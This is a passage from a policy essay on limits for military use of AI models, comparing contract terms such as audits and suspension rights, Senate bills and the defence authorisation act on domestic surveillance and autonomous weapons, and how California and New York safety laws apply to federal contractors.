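The developer could keep a "hash" of each day's log to guard against deleted evidence. A hash is a short code computed from the log's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone changes them. The developer couldn't use it to read the log. The government might still refuse, because a complete record of intelligence requests would be valuable to foreign spies. But the Department also needs records to investigate its own mistakes.

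The developer should also ask for notice of disputed uses. If government lawyers decided that a borderline use was allowed, they would have to tell the developer's security-cleared lawyers. They wouldn't need the developer's permission, so no commander would have to wait for an answer. A contract could borrow a timetable from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Her bill would give Congress 15 days' notice before the military first deploys a new category of high-risk AI, or notice within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

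The Department may not want to reveal its legal reasoning to a supplier. Developers also have a reason to avoid such disputes, since the D.C. Circuit counted one against Anthropic. The contract could provide that a good-faith objection isn't evidence of a supply-chain risk, although a contracting officer probably can't waive powers that a statute gives the secretary.

A right to suspend service would help most after a breach, because courts rarely order the government to stop and a developer that stops on its own risks defaulting on the contract. It is also the term the Department is least likely to accept, because it conflicts with Trump's June memorandum and a unit in combat can't wait for lawyers to resolve a dispute.

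A narrower right to cut off service might be acceptable. It could apply only to the office that broke the limit, only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem, and never during combat. OpenAI could then cut off an Army command that had profiled a city's residents without affecting air defences.

A developer that can get only two of these terms should probably choose the named prohibition and the audit. It needs the prohibition to have anything to enforce, and it may never learn of a violation without the audit.

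### What the Senate bills would forbid

A statute would change what "lawful" means. If Congress banned the analyst's task, even a contract whose only limit is the law would no longer permit it. The ban would cover every developer's models, including open ones that the Department runs on its own computers. Three Senate bills introduced in June 2026 show that this kind of limit is hard to draft even when the drafters don't have to bargain with a customer.

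Gillibrand's bill comes closest to turning Anthropic's two prohibitions into law. It would bar the Department from using AI to track Americans in the United States, map their associations, give them risk scores or compile dossiers on them. It makes an exception for counterintelligence, but only to deal with a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the Department's people, facilities or operations. The exception might cover an analyst investigating a known agent's surveillance of a naval base, but probably not one searching a whole city for suspicious movements.

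The bill would also ban most autonomous weapons, with exceptions for uses such as defending a base or a crewed ship against incoming attacks. The 50 drones searching a battlefield for enemy vehicles would be illegal unless an operator selected the targets.

Gillibrand would add a reporting clause to existing and new contracts. Developers would have to tell the Department about stolen models within 72 hours, and about worrying model behaviour within a week. The Department would have no matching duty to tell developers when it misuses their models.

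Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is stricter on purchased data than MeriTalk's summary suggested. It would ban using AI to track anyone's location in the United States, including with data from brokers, unless a warrant or individual court order authorised it or the law otherwise required it. The ban would apply to any use with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of tracking, so it avoids the gap that "intentionally" leaves in OpenAI's contract. The bill also uses fixed references, citing the Department's AI ethics principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025".

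But the bill has an exception that could undo its surveillance rules. Its ban on tracking is in section 7, and a later section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from section 7. A government lawyer could argue that a model analysing phone records is such a system. A court might reject that argument, since section 7 expressly covers intelligence analysis. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exemption to the weapons rules.

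Schiff would require a designated commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. The drones could probably attack only targets the commander had authorised, and a general order to destroy enemy vehicles might not be specific enough.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* is much weaker, because it has the same kind of qualifiers as the contracts. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a weapon that nobody can recall, then argue that a stop button isn't appropriate given the design. The bill's one firm requirement is that the Department's testing director certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets without supervision before the military uses it.

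### The defence authorisation act

The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, is the most likely way for any of this to become law. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

The Senate version would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. It would rely on the Department's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

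*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) compares the Senate version with the House version, which mostly requires the Department to update its own policy within a year. The update must preserve human command responsibility and set procedures for identifying the responsible commanders. The Senate version is more demanding but doesn't mention the existing waiver for urgent military needs, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it. The paper suggests that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to review them as the technology changes. An expiry date would also let the Department wait for the rules to lapse.

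| Proposal | Could the analyst profile Americans from purchased data? | Could the cloud model choose the drones' targets? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand's bill | No, unless the search concerns a specific threat to the Department | No | Referred to committee in June |
| Schiff's bill | Not without a court order, if the exemption doesn't apply | Only if the commander had authorised those targets | Referred to committee in June |
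| Kelly's bill | Yes, if otherwise lawful | Probably yes, after certification if nobody supervises the drones | Referred to committee in June; parts are in the Senate defence bill |
| Senate defence bill | Probably yes, if otherwise lawful | Probably yes, with supervision and testing | Approved in committee; not passed by the Senate |
| House defence bill | No reported ban | Probably yes, under the Department's updated policy | Passed by the House |

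None of these proposals had become law as of the latest public reports, from the second half of November 2026. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that work on a combined defence bill was under way. The two chambers can agree on a final text even if the full Senate never passes its own version.

Democrats won both chambers in the elections and take control in January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain. Republicans want to pass their priorities before January, but the two parties disagree about military spending and the conflict with Iran. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats have promised close oversight of the Pentagon's contracting, which might make more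 of the AI agreements public even if no bill passes.

### Protecting developers from retaliation

A developer that asks for a limit also needs to know that the government won't punish it for asking. In March, Sam Liccardo, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would bar federal agencies from retaliating against AI vendors, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026).

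The amendment failed in committee. *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, a news aggregator's account, quotes an opponent who said Congress hadn't yet worked out what to do about AI and shouldn't "jam it into this amendment". That is a fair objection to settling AI policy in a hurry, but Congress doesn't need to decide which military uses of AI are acceptable before it forbids agencies to blacklist a company for refusing a contract.

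Even if the amendment had passed, the Department could have argued that it was managing a risk rather than retaliating. Congress could answer that argument by requiring hostile intent in § 4713's definition of supply-chain risk, which would write Judge Henderson's dissent into the statute. The Department would probably object that a careless supplier can be as dangerous as a hostile one, but the Department could still decline to buy from a careless one.

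### State laws and federal contracts

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives legal force to some of the promises AI developers publish. Developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model, so it doesn't make a usage policy on surveillance enforceable.

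SB 53 also does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. The word "strictly" makes this exception fairly narrow. If a developer's framework promises a filter against biological-weapons requests on every version of its model, a contract that merely permits any lawful use doesn't strictly conflict with that promise, because the developer can supply the model with the filter on. A contract that requires removing the filter does conflict, so the developer could break its promise for that customer without a penalty. Google's reported duty to adjust its filters on request might create a conflict only when an official asked for a change.

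The exception lets a developer disregard part of its own framework by signing a contract that conflicts with it. If the contract is classified, California's attorney general may never find out. SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion may matter more than the contract exception, because a framework doesn't have to address the risks of a lawful military operation even if no contract conflicts with the framework.

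New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

New York's law may not have the same exception as California's, so a federal contractor should check the amended text. If there is no exception, the contractor would have to rely on the US Constitution for any exemption. States can't regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against its contractors, but contractors must generally obey state laws that apply to everyone.

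New Jersey banned contracts to detain people for immigration violations, but in 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for CoreCivic, a private prison company whose detention contract the ban would have ended. New York's position would be stronger, because the RAISE Act covers large developers whoever their customers are. But if New York tried to fine a developer for removing a filter at the Department's request, a court might decide that the state was interfering with military operations.

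Rubenstein (2021) argues that judges have applied rules made for clashes between governments to a different situation, in which a state regulates a private company doing federal work. His argument helps New York, since the developer chose to sign the contract. California avoided most of this litigation by writing the exception into its law, but this reduced its power over developers.

Congress could also override both laws. Basumallik and colleagues note that negotiators dropped such a provision from last year's defence bill shortly before it passed, and that the 2027 bill could include another. The same act could then require human judgment over autonomous weapons and override the state laws that make developers keep their published safety promises.
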